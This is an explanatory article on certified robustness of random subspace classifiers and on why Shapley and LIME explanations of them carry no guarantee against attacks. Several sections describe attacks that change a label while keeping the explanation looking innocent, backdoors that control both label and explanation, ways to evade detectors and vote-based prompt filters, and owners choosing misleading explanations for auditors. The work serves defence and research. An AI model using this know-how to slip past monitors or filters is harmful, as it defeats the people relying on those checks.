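# Why Shapley and LIME explanations of random subspace classifiers lack security guarantees

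## What are random subspace classifiers, Shapley values and LIME?

A random subspace classifier is a machine-learning system that classifies many random subsets of an input's features and returns the most common label. The features are usually words for a text and pixels for an image. In the version that security researchers use, a single model classifies each subset with the other features blanked out. An attacker who changes a few words affects only the subsets that contain those words, so for many inputs one can prove that changing any two words, for example, could not alter the label.

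If an attacker exceeds the proof's limit, as may happen, an analyst wants to know which words changed the label. The usual tools are Shapley values, which divide credit among features using a rule from game theory, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single prediction. Both give every feature a score, and the analyst reads the few features with the highest scores. But Wang and Jia (2026) point out in *EnsembleSHAP* that neither tool has a guarantee against an attacker who changes the label while keeping the explanation looking the same.

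### From decision forests to a defence

The random subspace method began as a way to make decision trees more accurate. A decision tree classifies an input through a sequence of tests on its features. A fully grown tree fits its training data perfectly but often does worse on new data. Ho (1998), in *The Random Subspace Method for Constructing Decision Forests*, grew many trees and gave each a random selection of the features. For each tree, Ho set the unselected features to a constant such as zero and trained on the rest. Each tree classifies a new input using only its own features, and the forest outputs the label with the most votes. In the main comparison, each tree got half of the features and each forest grew to 100 trees. The forests beat single trees on test data, though by little on a data set with only nine features. Ho's *Random Decision Forests* (1995) already contained the core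 idea, and Breiman's *Random Forests* lists the method among the forerunners of the much better known random forest technique.

Ho observed in the 1998 paper that a tree's output stays the same when an input changes only in features outside the tree's selection. Ho was interested in accuracy, not security, and saw this as a source of useful variety among the trees, but it also matters a great deal for security.

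The security version keeps the vote and this invariance, but it uses one model instead of a forest and makes the random selection when an input arrives, not during training. Levine and Feizi (2019) built it for images in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. Their system keeps a fixed number of randomly chosen pixels, blanks the others, records the model's label, and repeats this thousands of times. They train the model on images with the same kind of gaps so that it learns to classify from partial information. To distinguish missing pixels from black ones, they encode a grey value s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a missing pixel as (0, 0).

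Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, applied the idea to text as RanMASK. They replace words with the mask token used throughout the pretraining of BERT-family language models, so the model is already trained to work around gaps before it is trained for the task. In their example, an attacker has changed "I really like the movie" to "I truly like this movie". The system keeps three of the five words in each draw. Five draws yield three votes for positive, one for negative and one for neutral, so the output is positive.

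More recent papers vary the method. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to the ranking of search results, and *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) masks each token independently with a fixed probability, so the number of unmasked tokens varies between samples. Wang and Jia describe some filters for language-model prompts that also work by vote. The language model answers many perturbed copies of a prompt, a keyword check labels each answer harmful or harmless, and the combined labels determine whether the prompt is allowed through.

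An input has d features. A group is a random subset of exactly k of them, with the other d − k masked. The base model is the single classifier that labels each group, and the ensemble is the base model together with the vote. A label's vote share is the fraction of all possible groups for which the base model outputs that label, and the ensemble's answer is the label with the largest share. This is commonly called a majority vote, although with three or more labels the winner may have less than half. There are usually far too many groups to try them all, so in practice the ensemble estimates the vote shares from N randomly drawn groups.

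### What the vote can prove

Suppose an attacker replaces up to T features of an input and leaves the other features, and the base model itself, alone. A group that contains none of the changed features looks exactly the same before and after the attack, so the base model outputs the same label for it. Only groups with at least one changed feature can switch. Write C(d, k) for the number of ways to choose k items out of d. There are C(d, k) groups in all, and C(d − T, k) of them avoid the changed features entirely. The share within the attacker's reach is therefore at most

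Δ = 1 − C(d − T, k) / C(d, k)

Levine and Feizi prove that no label's vote share can change by more than Δ, whatever the attacker writes into the changed positions. If the winning label's share minus Δ is above 0.5, the ensemble's label cannot change. This is the prediction certificate, a proof for one particular input that changing up to T features cannot alter the ensemble's label. Because a share above 0.5 is hard to reach with many labels, Levine and Feizi also give a version that requires the winner's share minus Δ to exceed the runner-up's share plus Δ. For two labels and exact vote shares, the two conditions are equivalent.

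If a text has 20 words and each group keeps 4 of them, there are C(20, 4) = 4,845 groups, few enough to count exactly. In this example, there are two labels, with vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Changed words (T) | Groups with at least one changed word | Affected share (Δ) | Winner's share in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 969 | 0.200 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 1,785 | 0.368 | 0.532 |
| 3 | 2,465 | 0.509 | 0.391 |

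The certificate guarantees that changing any one or two words cannot flip the label, whatever replaces them. It does not cover three changed words, but an attack that changes three may still fail. The attacker would have to move just over 0.4 of all groups from one label to the other, and changing three words can affect only 0.509 of them, so roughly four in five of the affected groups must switch. Whether they do depends on the base model and the attacker's skill.

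This is when an analyst needs an explanation. The analyst has a 20-word text with a wrong label, but not the original, and wants a short list of words that includes the three changed ones.

The number of changed features the certificate can cover depends heavily on k. Changing a single feature affects exactly k/d of the groups, so a small k limits the effect. With Ho's setting of half the features per vote, one change would affect half of all groups, and the certificate would fail even for a unanimous ensemble. But a small k also gives the base model little information. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, Levine and Feizi got an accuracy of only 32% with 5 pixels per group. With 45 pixels, accuracy rose to 96.7%, and they could certify the correct label for at least half of the test images against any change of up to 8 pixels. With 100 pixels, accuracy rose to 98.75%,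 but that limit fell to 4 pixels. On ImageNet, a much harder task with 1,000 classes, the model with the best certificates had an accuracy of 61%, compared with about 76% for an ordinary network.

Masking harms accuracy more on text, because a few words may carry the whole meaning. On AG News, a set of short news items sorted by topic, Zeng and colleagues could mask 90% of the words and still reach an accuracy of 91.1%, with a median certificate of five words. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences sorted by sentiment, their best median certificate was two words. That required masking 70% of the words, which gave an accuracy of 83.3%, compared with 92.4% under light masking. At 90% masking, accuracy on SST-2 fell to 49.6%, no better than chance. If "love" is the only word in a sentence that shows its sentiment, most groups of unmasked words will not contain it.

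Sampling weakens the certificate a little more, because an ensemble that draws N groups only estimates the vote shares. The certificate therefore has to use a lower confidence bound on the winner's share instead of the observed share. Suppose the observed share for the 20-word text is 0.9. With N = 100, the lower bound at 95% confidence (by the standard Clopper–Pearson method) is about 0.84, and subtracting 0.368 leaves less than half, so the prediction is no longer certified against two changed words. With N = 1,000, the bound is about 0.88 and the prediction is still certified. Levine and Feizi use 10,000 groups for the bound. Their certificate applies to the vote over all possible groups, while a deployed ensemble that samples its vote has a small error rate of its own, or abstains when the vote is too close.

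RanMASK's certified word counts for AG News and SST-2 rest on an estimate, so unlike Levine and Feizi's pixel counts, they are not worst-case proofs. Zeng and colleagues subtract β × Δ where Levine and Feizi subtract Δ. Here β is the probability that the base model outputs the winning label for a group, given that the group contains a changed word. The inequality is correct, because the winning label can lose votes only from groups that had voted for it. But β depends on which words the attacker changes, and the defender does not know those words. Zeng and colleagues estimate β by averaging over random choices of words, find it close to the overall vote share, and then use the vote share in its place. An attacker has no reason to choose words at random. In the earlier example of a 20-word text with a vote share of 0.85 and two changed words, setting β to 0.85 leaves 0.85 − 0.313 = 0.537,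 and the text passes. But the dissenting votes could all lie in groups that avoid the two changed words. Every affected group would then have voted for the winner, β would be 1, and the winner's share could drop to 0.482.

A certificate also gives only a lower bound on the number of changes an attack needs. When Levine and Feizi attacked their own MNIST ensemble, the attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed, nearly four times the certified 8. This result comes from one attack on 275 images, and a better attack might need fewer pixels. For text, Wang and Jia report that attackers who can change a fairly large number of words defeat such ensembles on a significant proportion of inputs.

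### Shapley values

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley studied how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players who produced them. Each player might have produced a different amount alone or with other partners. Dividing the total requires only a function v that gives, for every set S of players, the amount that S would produce without the others.

To explain a classifier, the features become the players, and v(S) becomes the model's output when only the features in S are present. For an ensemble the natural output is the vote share of the predicted label. The rule that supplies v(S) is the value function, and everything in a Shapley explanation depends on it. The Shapley value of feature i is

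φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S of features that do not include i. The second bracket is the difference that feature i makes when it joins S. The first is a weight, and it has a simple meaning. Imagine adding the features one at a time in a random order. The weight is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i. So the Shapley value is the average difference that a feature makes on arrival, over all orders of arrival.

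Suppose a classifier gives the two-word review "not good" a 0.9 probability of being negative. With only "not" present the output is 0.7, with only "good" it is 0.1, and with neither it is 0.5. Each word's Shapley value is the average of what it adds to the output over the two possible orders. If "not" comes first it adds 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and if it comes second it adds 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so its Shapley value is 0.5. If "good" comes first it adds 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, and if it comes second it adds 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, so its Shapley value is −0.1. The word "good" lowers the output on its own but raises it after "not", and its Shapley value averages these two effects.

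The case for this particular average rests on four axioms.

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the output with all features minus the output with none. In the example, 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9 − 0.5.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set of other features get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never makes any difference gets zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

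Only the Shapley value satisfies all four. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought a closely related uniqueness result to machine learning, and its method, SHAP, made Shapley values a standard tool there. This result uses three properties. Local accuracy corresponds to efficiency, and missingness gives a score of zero to any feature that the input lacks. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same, whatever other features are present, that feature's score must not fall.

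People treat Shapley values as the principled choice because of these axioms, each of which constrains how the scores follow from a value function. An attacker who rewrites three words of a text produces a new value function. The axioms guarantee that the scores divide this new function fairly, but not that the three rewritten words get the highest scores.

The formula also requires v for every subset of the features, which for 20 words means 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, values. Practical methods compute only a sample of these values, but the amount of computation is still a problem for ensembles because each value requires a separate vote.

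### LIME

A complicated model may look fairly simple near a single input, so LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model there and uses it as the explanation. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) wanted to help people judge whether to rely on a prediction, and whether to rely on the model at all.

1. Perturb. Describe the text by a list of ones, one for each word, and make many variants in which some of the ones have become zeros. For each variant, LIME draws at random how many words to keep and then which.
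2. Query. Turn each variant back into a text without the missing words and record the model's output for it.
3. Weight. Give each variant a weight that falls off exponentially with the square of its distance from the original, so that variants close to the original count most.
4. Fit. Find the linear model that best predicts the recorded outputs from the zeros and ones, counting errors by weight. To keep the result readable, LIME first selects a limited number of words with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refits the model on those words.

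The coefficients are the explanation. A large positive coefficient marks a word whose presence raises the output for the label in question.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two ways LIME can fail. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no linear model will describe it well. Some behaviour also can't be described by which pieces of the input are present or absent. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", no patch of the picture is responsible. The researchers suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the sampled variants and showing the user the result. This is sensible, but it measures average fit over LIME's own samples, and an analyst who suspects tampering cares about a few particular words.

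The two-word review shows how LIME and Shapley values can differ. Let the distance be the number of missing words, and choose the width of the weighting so that the full text has weight 1, each single word 1/2 and the empty text 1/16. The best linear fit to the four outputs then gives "not" a coefficient of 0.71 and "good" a coefficient of 0.11, whereas the Shapley value of "good" was −0.1. Neither answer is a mistake; the signs differ because the two methods weight the texts differently. LIME gives more weight to texts close to the full one, where "not" is usually present and "good" pushes the output towards "negative". The Shapley value gives equal weight to both orders of adding the words, and "good" has the opposite effect when it is added first. The linear fit also gives 0.87 for the full text instead of 0.9, so LIME's scores, unlike Shapley values, do not account exactly for the prediction.

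Lundberg and Lee traced the disagreement to the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues chose theirs by judgement. With a different weighting, which gives a variant with m of the d words the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, m) × m × (d − m) ]

and with no penalty on the number of words in the explanation, the same regression returns Shapley values exactly. The weight is infinite for the full text and for the empty one, which forces the linear model to match the true output at both ends. In the example that means an output of 0.5 with no words and 0.9 with both, and the best fit to the two single-word outputs is then 0.5 for "not" and −0.1 for "good", as before. This regression is the basis of Kernel SHAP, a widely used way to estimate Shapley values from samples. LIME and Shapley explanations are therefore closely related, and a weakness in how an explainer removes features will tend to affect both.

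### The value function is a choice

Both Shapley values and LIME require a definition of what it means for a feature to be absent. Most models accept only complete inputs, so the explainer has to substitute something for a missing feature, such as a word.

Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average output over inputs that share the features in S. This is hard to compute, so they offer approximations. One replaces missing features with values from the data, as if features were independent. A cruder one uses average values, which is correct only if the features are independent and the model is linear. LIME drops a word from a text or greys out a patch of an image. All of these methods are reasonable, but they can give very different scores. Suppose the explainer of the two-word review "not good" replaces missing words with common ones instead of blanks, using "very" for "not" and "bad"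 for "good". Suppose also that the classifier's probability for "negative" is still 0.9 for "not good", and is 0.2 for "not bad", 0.05 for "very good" and 0.95 for "very bad". Changing only the replacement words reduces the Shapley value of "not" to 0.05, a tenth of what it was, and leaves that of "good" at −0.1.

The choice still has to be made for a random subspace classifier, even though its base model has learned to handle inputs with missing features. The ensemble also removes features, and the two removals can happen in either order. Under the masked value function, the explainer masks the absent features first, and the ensemble then draws its k features from all d positions. Some of those positions are already blank, so the base model receives groups with fewer than k real features. Under the redrawn value function, the ensemble draws its k features only from those still present, so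 every group has k real features.

The difference is large. Suppose an explainer removes 10 of the 20 words. If it masks them, only 210 of the 4,845 groups, about 4%, still hold four real words. The average group holds two, and 210 groups hold none. The base model was trained on four-word fragments, but nearly all of the explainer's information about the ensemble comes from shorter ones. If the ensemble redraws instead, the base model always gets four real words, as in normal use.

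Under redrawing, the ensemble cannot draw a group when fewer than k features are present. Wang and Jia, who define the Shapley value of an ensemble this way, set the vote share in such cases to 1/C, where C is the number of labels, as if the base model guessed at random. They call this assumption necessary, and the redrawn value function does need some such convention. The masked value function does not, because the base model outputs a label even for a completely blank text. But that label may be far from an even guess, and it is used to compute the Shapley value of every word.

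## What does it mean for an explanation to be secure?

An explanation can only be secure against a particular attacker with a particular aim. The analyst with the 20-word text worries that an attacker will keep the rewritten words off the list. A customer who asks why a bank refused a loan worries that the bank will pick a flattering explanation. A method that protects one of them may not protect the other.

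### Three adversaries

Noppel and Wressnegger, in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a type of survey), sort attacks on explanations by what the attacker can manipulate: the input, the model, or the whole system that outputs labels and explanations. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, adds the training data to these targets. The adversaries that matter most here are someone who edits the input, someone who poisons the training data, and a model owner who wants to mislead an auditor.

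The prediction certificate assumes an attacker who controls only the input text or image. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which edits will work, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. The certificate holds against both because it covers every edit of up to T features.

An attacker who poisons the training data acts earlier and changes the base model itself. The aim is often to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a rare word, appears in the input. The prediction certificate compares two inputs under the same base model, so it's still mathematically correct when computed on a poisoned model, but the label it certifies may be the one the attacker planted.

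Noppel describes poisoning as a largely unexplored way to attack explanations. One early attack surrounds a target example with poisoned ones to alter its explanation, but this takes a lot of resources and affects only a few examples. An attack in a master's thesis that Noppel discusses planted manipulated explanations in some settings, but it required altering every training example, and changing the graphics card or the order of training batches was enough to stop it.

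A model owner who wants to mislead an auditor controls the model, the explainer and the report that the auditor reads. For example, the owner can hide a biased model by training several unbiased ones and reporting, for each decision, the explanation of whichever unbiased model agrees best with the biased one. A subtler method is to build a classifier that behaves well only on the perturbed inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. The Shapley axioms don't help an auditor who cannot check which model or value function produced the reported scores.

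*SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2023) surveys explanation methods in computer security and sorts the field by who uses the explanation. The team reviewed more than 300 papers, selected 75 studies and found three groups of users: people who act on a model's output, such as malware analysts; people who build the model; and adversaries. Explanations help these groups make decisions, check the model, check the explanations, or strengthen an attack. An adversary may use them during training or after deployment.

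A list of attack points can miss that an attacker may see the explanation too. The attacker can then use the scores to find which words matter and change them. Nadeem and colleagues criticise security papers that offer explanations to users and designers while also exposing those explanations to adversaries. A guarantee for the analyst should therefore hold even if the attacker can read the scores. The survey also found that 58% of the works aimed to assist users, but only 14% of cases included user studies, so there is little evidence on how well analysts can use such lists, even without an attack.

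### When the explainer has something to hide

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that a hostile model owner defeats all post-hoc explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, which use a separate algorithm to explain a decision after it is made. The people who produce an explanation and the people who read it want the same thing when developers debug their own model, but not when a bank refuses a loan. The applicant may use the explanation to contest the decision, so the bank has an incentive to give one that is hard to contest.

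The bank may not even need to lie, because a local explanation, which covers a single decision, can take many defensible forms. For the review "not good", changing the replacement words cut the Shapley value of "not" to a tenth of its size. A provider who wanted to hide the influence of "not" could choose those words and give a respectable reason for the choice. Bordt and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot detect this kind of selection. At best, outsiders can test whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and in more typical cases they would do better to test the decisions directly. The researchers conclude that if society is unwilling to give the owner any discretion, it should forbid black-box models and require models that are interpretable or otherwise constrained by design.

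Noppel and Wressnegger are more hopeful about audits. An explanation gives an outsider more to check than a classifier's label does, because it contains many numbers instead of a single value. But they don't settle how far public authorities could use this to verify a system's inner workings, and Noppel's 2026 dissertation still lists the question as open.

Another possible reply is to have a regulator fix the explainer, its value function and its random seed in advance, and then rerun the computation. This would stop an owner from trying different settings and picking a convenient explanation, but not from designing a model with the fixed explainer in mind. The regulator would also need access to the model, and could then test the decisions directly, as Bordt and colleagues recommend.

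Bordt and colleagues' argument is weaker when the analyst works for the organisation that runs the ensemble. They count debugging as cooperative and think local explanations can help with it in various ways. The analyst can choose the explainer and has no reason to choose a misleading one. But an opponent who cannot choose the value function may still choose the text the analyst applies it to.

### Two goals

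An attacker can try to change the label, the explanation or both. Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish three kinds of attack that take the explanation into account:

| Attack | Label | Explanation | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | Stays the same | Changes | Distract an analyst, or make a decision look fairer than it is |
| Explanation-preserving | Changes | Stays the same | Hide tampering with the input |
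| Dual | Changes | Changes | Change the label and direct attention to innocent features |

Suppose the ensemble correctly labels the 20-word text harmful. A prediction-preserving attack keeps that label but fills the top of the list with prepositions, so the decision looks arbitrary. An explanation-preserving attack rewrites three words to change the label to "harmless" but leaves the positions on the list unchanged.

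Without the original text, the analyst has no earlier explanation to compare with the new one and can only hope that the list includes the changed words. An attacker who reproduces the original list and one who fills it with other innocent words both succeed, although the taxonomy puts them in different rows. For example, some attacks on images insert a visible patch and choose its pixels so that the explainer gives the patch low scores. Noppel and Wressnegger count this as a dual attack, but its purpose is to hide tampering. A useful guarantee for the analyst has to cover both kinds of attack.

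### A demonstration on images

*Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) showed that hiding an attack from an explainer can be easy. The paper studied image classifiers whose explainers produce a map with an importance score for each pixel. An ordinary attack changes the pixels slightly, in many small steps, until the model outputs the attacker's chosen label. The map for the altered image often looks wrong, and people had hoped to use this to catch attacks.

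Zhang and colleagues added the map to the attacker's objective. Their attack minimises

prediction loss + λ × map loss

while it keeps the change to every pixel below a fixed limit. The prediction loss is small when the model is confident in the target label. The map loss is the squared distance between the current map and the map the attacker wants, which can be that of the untouched image. The number λ sets the balance between the two. The attacker is white-box, with full access to both the classifier and the explainer.

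They tested two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, each on 1,000 ImageNet images that the network had classified correctly. They used four explainers. One measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, one uses the network's internal activations, one trains a second network to predict the map, and one, MASK, searches for the parts of the image whose replacement with noise most reduces the output. The attack produced the randomly chosen target label in 96–100% of cases, compared with 100% for an ordinary attack that targets only the label.

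To compare two maps, the researchers divided the number of pixels highlighted in both by the number highlighted in at least one. If two maps highlight 300 pixels each and share 200, the score is 200/400 = 0.5. The average score was above 0.5 for every explainer. With MASK on ResNet it was 0.65, while the ordinary attack scored 0.21. On a competition-winning skin-cancer classifier, all four explainers scored above 0.62. The 0.5 threshold comes from object detection, so it only roughly indicates what an analyst would notice. Still, the comparison suggests that explanations can expose attackers who ignore them but are much less useful against attackers who take them into account.

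A separate detector did no better once the attacker accounted for it. The detector smooths an image and checks whether the label changes. It caught 98.6% of the basic attacks on MASK, but only 16.5% after Zhang and colleagues added the detector to the attack's objective.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness to the explainer's map, which describes only part of what determines the classifier's label. An attacker can therefore change either one without changing the other. They also found that an attack on one type of explainer often fails against another, and they suggest using several types at once or training explainers on attacked images.

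Later work extended the attack to the other adversaries. Noppel describes backdoors that control both the label and the explanation when a trigger appears. These backdoors evade SentiNet and Februus, two defences that locate triggers with GradCAM, a popular kind of importance map. The backdoored model's map highlights a different region, so Februus cuts out and repaints the wrong part of the image. Noppel also combines two adversaries in one attack, which plants the trigger with poisoned data and disguises the map with a small change to each input. Noppel found that ordinary adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs and ignores explanations, was enough to make GradCAM maps robust in the experiments, but did not prove that it works against every attack.

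We can infer fairly little from these results about Shapley values or LIME on a random subspace classifier. Zhang and colleagues tested neither explainer, although MASK also works by removing parts of the input. Their attack can change every pixel slightly, whereas the attacker of the 20-word text replaces a few words completely. A list of changed features isn't useful when every pixel has changed.

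### Stability and detection

A defender against prediction-preserving attacks wants stability, which means that if two inputs have the same label and differ by at most δ, their explanations differ by at most ε. A defender against explanation-preserving attacks wants detection, which means that if an attacker changes at most T features and the label changes, the top-e list for the altered input contains at least a certain number of the changed features. The certified detection size is the minimum that one can prove.

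An explainer that ignores the text and ranks the words from first to last is perfectly stable, because its ranking never changes. But if an attacker rewrites the last three words of a 20-word text, its top-5 list contains none of them. A list of all 20 words would always include the changed ones, so a detection guarantee is only informative if the list is short.

A strong stability guarantee can prevent detection of an attack if it also applies when the label changes. Suppose a method guarantees that the top-5 word lists before and after any three-word change share at least four positions in the text. If the attacker changes three words outside the original list, at most one of them can enter the new list. In general, if the two lists of length e must share at least s positions, at most e − s changed features from outside the old list can appear in the new one. Noppel and Wressnegger likewise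 write that all the stability definitions in their survey help an attacker who wants to preserve the explanation.

Requiring the explanation to change by some minimum amount whenever the label does would not ensure that it identifies the words an attacker altered. Suppose the original explanation listed words 2, 5 and 9, and the attacker rewrites words 14, 17 and 20. A new list of words 1, 7 and 11 would satisfy the requirement but include none of the rewritten words. If the attacker had instead rewritten words 2, 5 and 9, the correct list would be the same as before and would fail the requirement. The requirement would also help a dual attacker, who wants the explanation to change, as Noppel and Wressnegger point out.

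With two labels, Shapley scores change greatly when the label changes, even if the votes hardly move. The vote shares of the two labels add up to 1 for every set of present words, so each word's Shapley value for one label is the negative of its value for the other. If the attacker barely tips the vote, the new label's scores are roughly the old ones with the signs reversed, and the old ranking is nearly upside down. An attacker who wanted to restore the original list would have to overcome this reversal, but the attacker only needs to keep three words out of the top five, which the reversal doesn't necessarily prevent.

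An explainer can be both stable and able to detect attacks if stability is required only when the label stays the same. Its explanations could then remain steady under harmless edits and still identify the changed words after a successful attack. But each property needs its own proof. According to Wang and Jia, existing theory on robust explanations deals largely with attacks that preserve the prediction, so most of it provides no guarantee when an attack changes the label.

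### Missing guarantees and known attacks

A method can lack a proven guarantee without anyone having broken it. Wang and Jia support the claim that no guarantee had been proved by reviewing earlier theory, and say that theirs is the first provable robustness against explanation-preserving attacks. A single earlier theorem would refute this. Noppel's dissertation gives some independent support, since it still lists guarantees for explainers that don't rely on gradients as an open question, though certificates of stability exist for some methods.

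Showing that an attack works requires running it against the specific explainer and ensemble, with a stated group size, number of sampled groups and value function, and reporting how often the label changes while the changed words stay off the list. The result also needs a baseline, because a random list of five of the 20 words misses all three changed words with probability C(17, 5)/C(20, 5), or about 40%. A miss rate of 40% would mean that the list is no better than chance, but not that the attacker caused this. Comparing the attack with one that changes the label but ignores the explanation would help separate deliberate hiding from ordinary inaccuracy.

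One counterexample, in which a base model gives the wrong label and the changed words get low scores, rules out a guarantee for all base models. It does not prove the stronger claim that no guarantee is possible, because one could still hold under extra conditions, for example on how the base model treats groups that contain changed words.

Failed attacks cannot establish a guarantee, because a single untried attack might still succeed. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose three of the 20 positions and fill them, which is too many for any experiment to try.

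## Why is an ensemble costly to explain, and what do the shortcuts lose?

Shapley values and LIME both require a model's output on many altered versions of an input, and an ensemble has to hold a separate vote for each version. If the explainer makes M altered versions and the ensemble draws N groups for each, one explanation takes M × N queries to the base model. Wang and Jia point out that both numbers can exceed 1,000 in practice. With 1,000 of each, a base model that handles 1,000 queries a second would classify a text in one second, but explaining the result would take a million queries and about 17 minutes.

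For a short text, much of this work is repetition. With 20 words and four words per group, the base model's only possible inputs are subsets of up to four words, and there are 6,196 of these, including the blank text. An analyst who stored the base model's label for each subset could calculate every vote share the explainer needs, under either value function, without querying the model again. This is impractical for longer texts, because a 200-word review with 40 words per group has about 2 × 10⁴² groups.

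Analysts can save computation by explaining the base model instead of the ensemble, or by using few queries. Both shortcuts can produce the wrong list of words.

### Explaining the base model

If the explainer bypasses the vote and queries the base model directly, a thousand altered versions of the input require only a thousand queries. Wang and Jia do this for the Shapley and LIME explanations they compare with their own method, and note that explanations of the base model may not be faithful to the ensemble.

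The ensemble never runs the base model on the full text. With four words per group, the base model's behaviour on five or more words cannot affect any vote. Completely changing that behaviour would change the explanation of the base model without changing the ensemble's labels.

Suppose a 20-word request contains four slang terms for a drug, the word "fictional" and the word "not". The base model outputs "harmful" if it sees at least one slang term, unless it also sees "fictional" without "not". It therefore labels the full text harmful. The ensemble agrees, with 2,573 of the 4,845 groups, a vote share of 0.531. Counting the groups gives the following results, with Shapley values for the ensemble under the masked value function:

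| Word | Base model's label if the word is masked | Shapley value for the base model | Vote share for "harmful" if the word is masked | Shapley value for the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | harmless | 0.467 | 0.518 | 0.004 |
| Any one slang term | harmful | 0.217 | 0.434 | 0.145 |
| "fictional" | harmful | −0.333 | 0.624 | −0.052 |

Masking "not" changes the base model's label but hardly moves the ensemble's vote, because the word matters only in the 62 groups that also contain "fictional" and a slang term. Masking one of the four slang terms doesn't change the base model's label, which requires only one of them to be present. But it does turn the ensemble's majority to "harmless", because the vote depends on how many groups contain at least one slang term. An explanation of the base model ranks "not" first, with more than twice the score of any slang term. In an explanation of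 the ensemble, "not" scores about a thirtieth as much as the slang terms.

This is likely to happen whenever the base model relies on combinations of words. A four-word group contains a given pair of the 20 words about 3% of the time, and a given three words about 0.4%. Negation and irony can therefore dominate an explanation of the base model but barely affect the vote.

Attackers use the same shortcut. In Wang and Jia's tests, an attacker targeting the ensemble ranks words by deleting each one in turn and querying the base model, assuming that the same words matter to the ensemble. The attacker then replaces words in order of importance. In the example, this attacker would start with "not" and achieve very little, but an attacker can check each attempt with one vote. An analyst can also delete the listed words and repeat the vote, though this only tests whether the words matter, not whether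 someone tampered with them.

### Using few queries

Permutation sampling, a common way to estimate Shapley values, averages each word's contribution over a random sample of word orders instead of all of them. One pass adds d words one at a time in a single order and takes about d queries. Wang and Jia use a limit of 1,000 queries for text classification, which allows about 47 passes over a typical 21-word SST-2 sentence but only 5 over a 200-word review. LIME has a similar problem, because it has to estimate 200 coefficients from 1,000 variants of the review.

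Five passes are very few. If the model returns only a label, and the label switches once in each pass, all the credit in that pass goes to the one word that switched it. At most five of the 200 words then get a nonzero score. A word with a true Shapley value of 0.2, a fifth of the total, gets zero with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With 47 passes, the probability is about 0.003%. A model that returns probabilities gives smoother scores, but with five passes each score is still an average of only five numbers.

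If the explainer queries the ensemble, there is a second source of error, because each vote share is itself an estimate from N groups. With m passes and fresh groups for every vote, the variance of a word's score is at most

(σ² + 1/(2N)) / m

where σ² measures how much the word's true contribution varies from one order to another. The σ² term is the explainer's sampling error, and 1/(2N) is the ensemble's. Drawing more groups per vote reduces only the ensemble's error, while more passes reduce both. For the 200-word review with N = 1,000 and five passes, the ensemble's error alone can give a standard error of 0.01. The average Shapley value of the 200 words is at most 0.005. So a million queries may not be enough to tell an average word from an irrelevant one.

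The formula also suggests that the million queries are better used with a single group per vote, which allows 5,000 passes instead of five. The bound on the ensemble's part of the standard error is still 0.01, but the explainer's part falls by a factor of about 30. This works because a Shapley value is a weighted sum of vote shares, so independent errors in the votes average out. They would not average out this way if the explainer used the winning label instead of the vote share. Even with this method, 1,000 queries in total are too few, since the standard error for a 21-word sentence could be about 0.1, twice the average score.

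### How much the lists change

LIME is most often criticised for being unstable, according to *Green LIME* (2025). Each run draws new variants of the input, so the explanation can change between runs unless the user fixes the random seed. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) adds that users may not be able to tell whether the explainer or the model causes the variation.

SHAP has the same problem. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, using tables of credit, income and medical data. They kept the model and the input fixed and ran the explainer five times, and each run filled in missing features from a new random sample of 100 records. In one example, where the model rejected a loan application with high confidence, one run attributed the rejection to the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, while another attributed it to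 savings, the checking account and credit history.

For a neural network trained on a large credit data set with ten features, the top feature differed in 42.9% of all pairs of runs. On two smaller data sets, the usual top feature kept its place in about 96–97% of runs. Explanations could be unstable even when predictions were confident. The scores themselves changed very little, and a standard measure of the distance between two sets of scores flagged almost no pairs. When several features have similar scores, a small error is enough to reorder them.

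Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, got steadier results from SHAP. They ran each explainer 50 times on each of 50 inputs and measured how far down the ranking they could go before the scores of different features began to overlap. On two of their four data sets, SHAP gave practically identical scores every time. For random forests, SHAP's ranking was reliable at least as far down as LIME's for 74% to 100% of inputs, depending on the data set.

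The two studies may be compatible, since Conti and colleagues gave their explainers the same background data, while Hwang and colleagues drew new records for every run. Hwang and colleagues' budget was large enough to cover all 1,024 subsets of the ten features, so most of the disagreement on the large credit data set probably came from the replacement records. An explainer that always uses the same mask token would avoid this error but would still have to sample word orders or variants.

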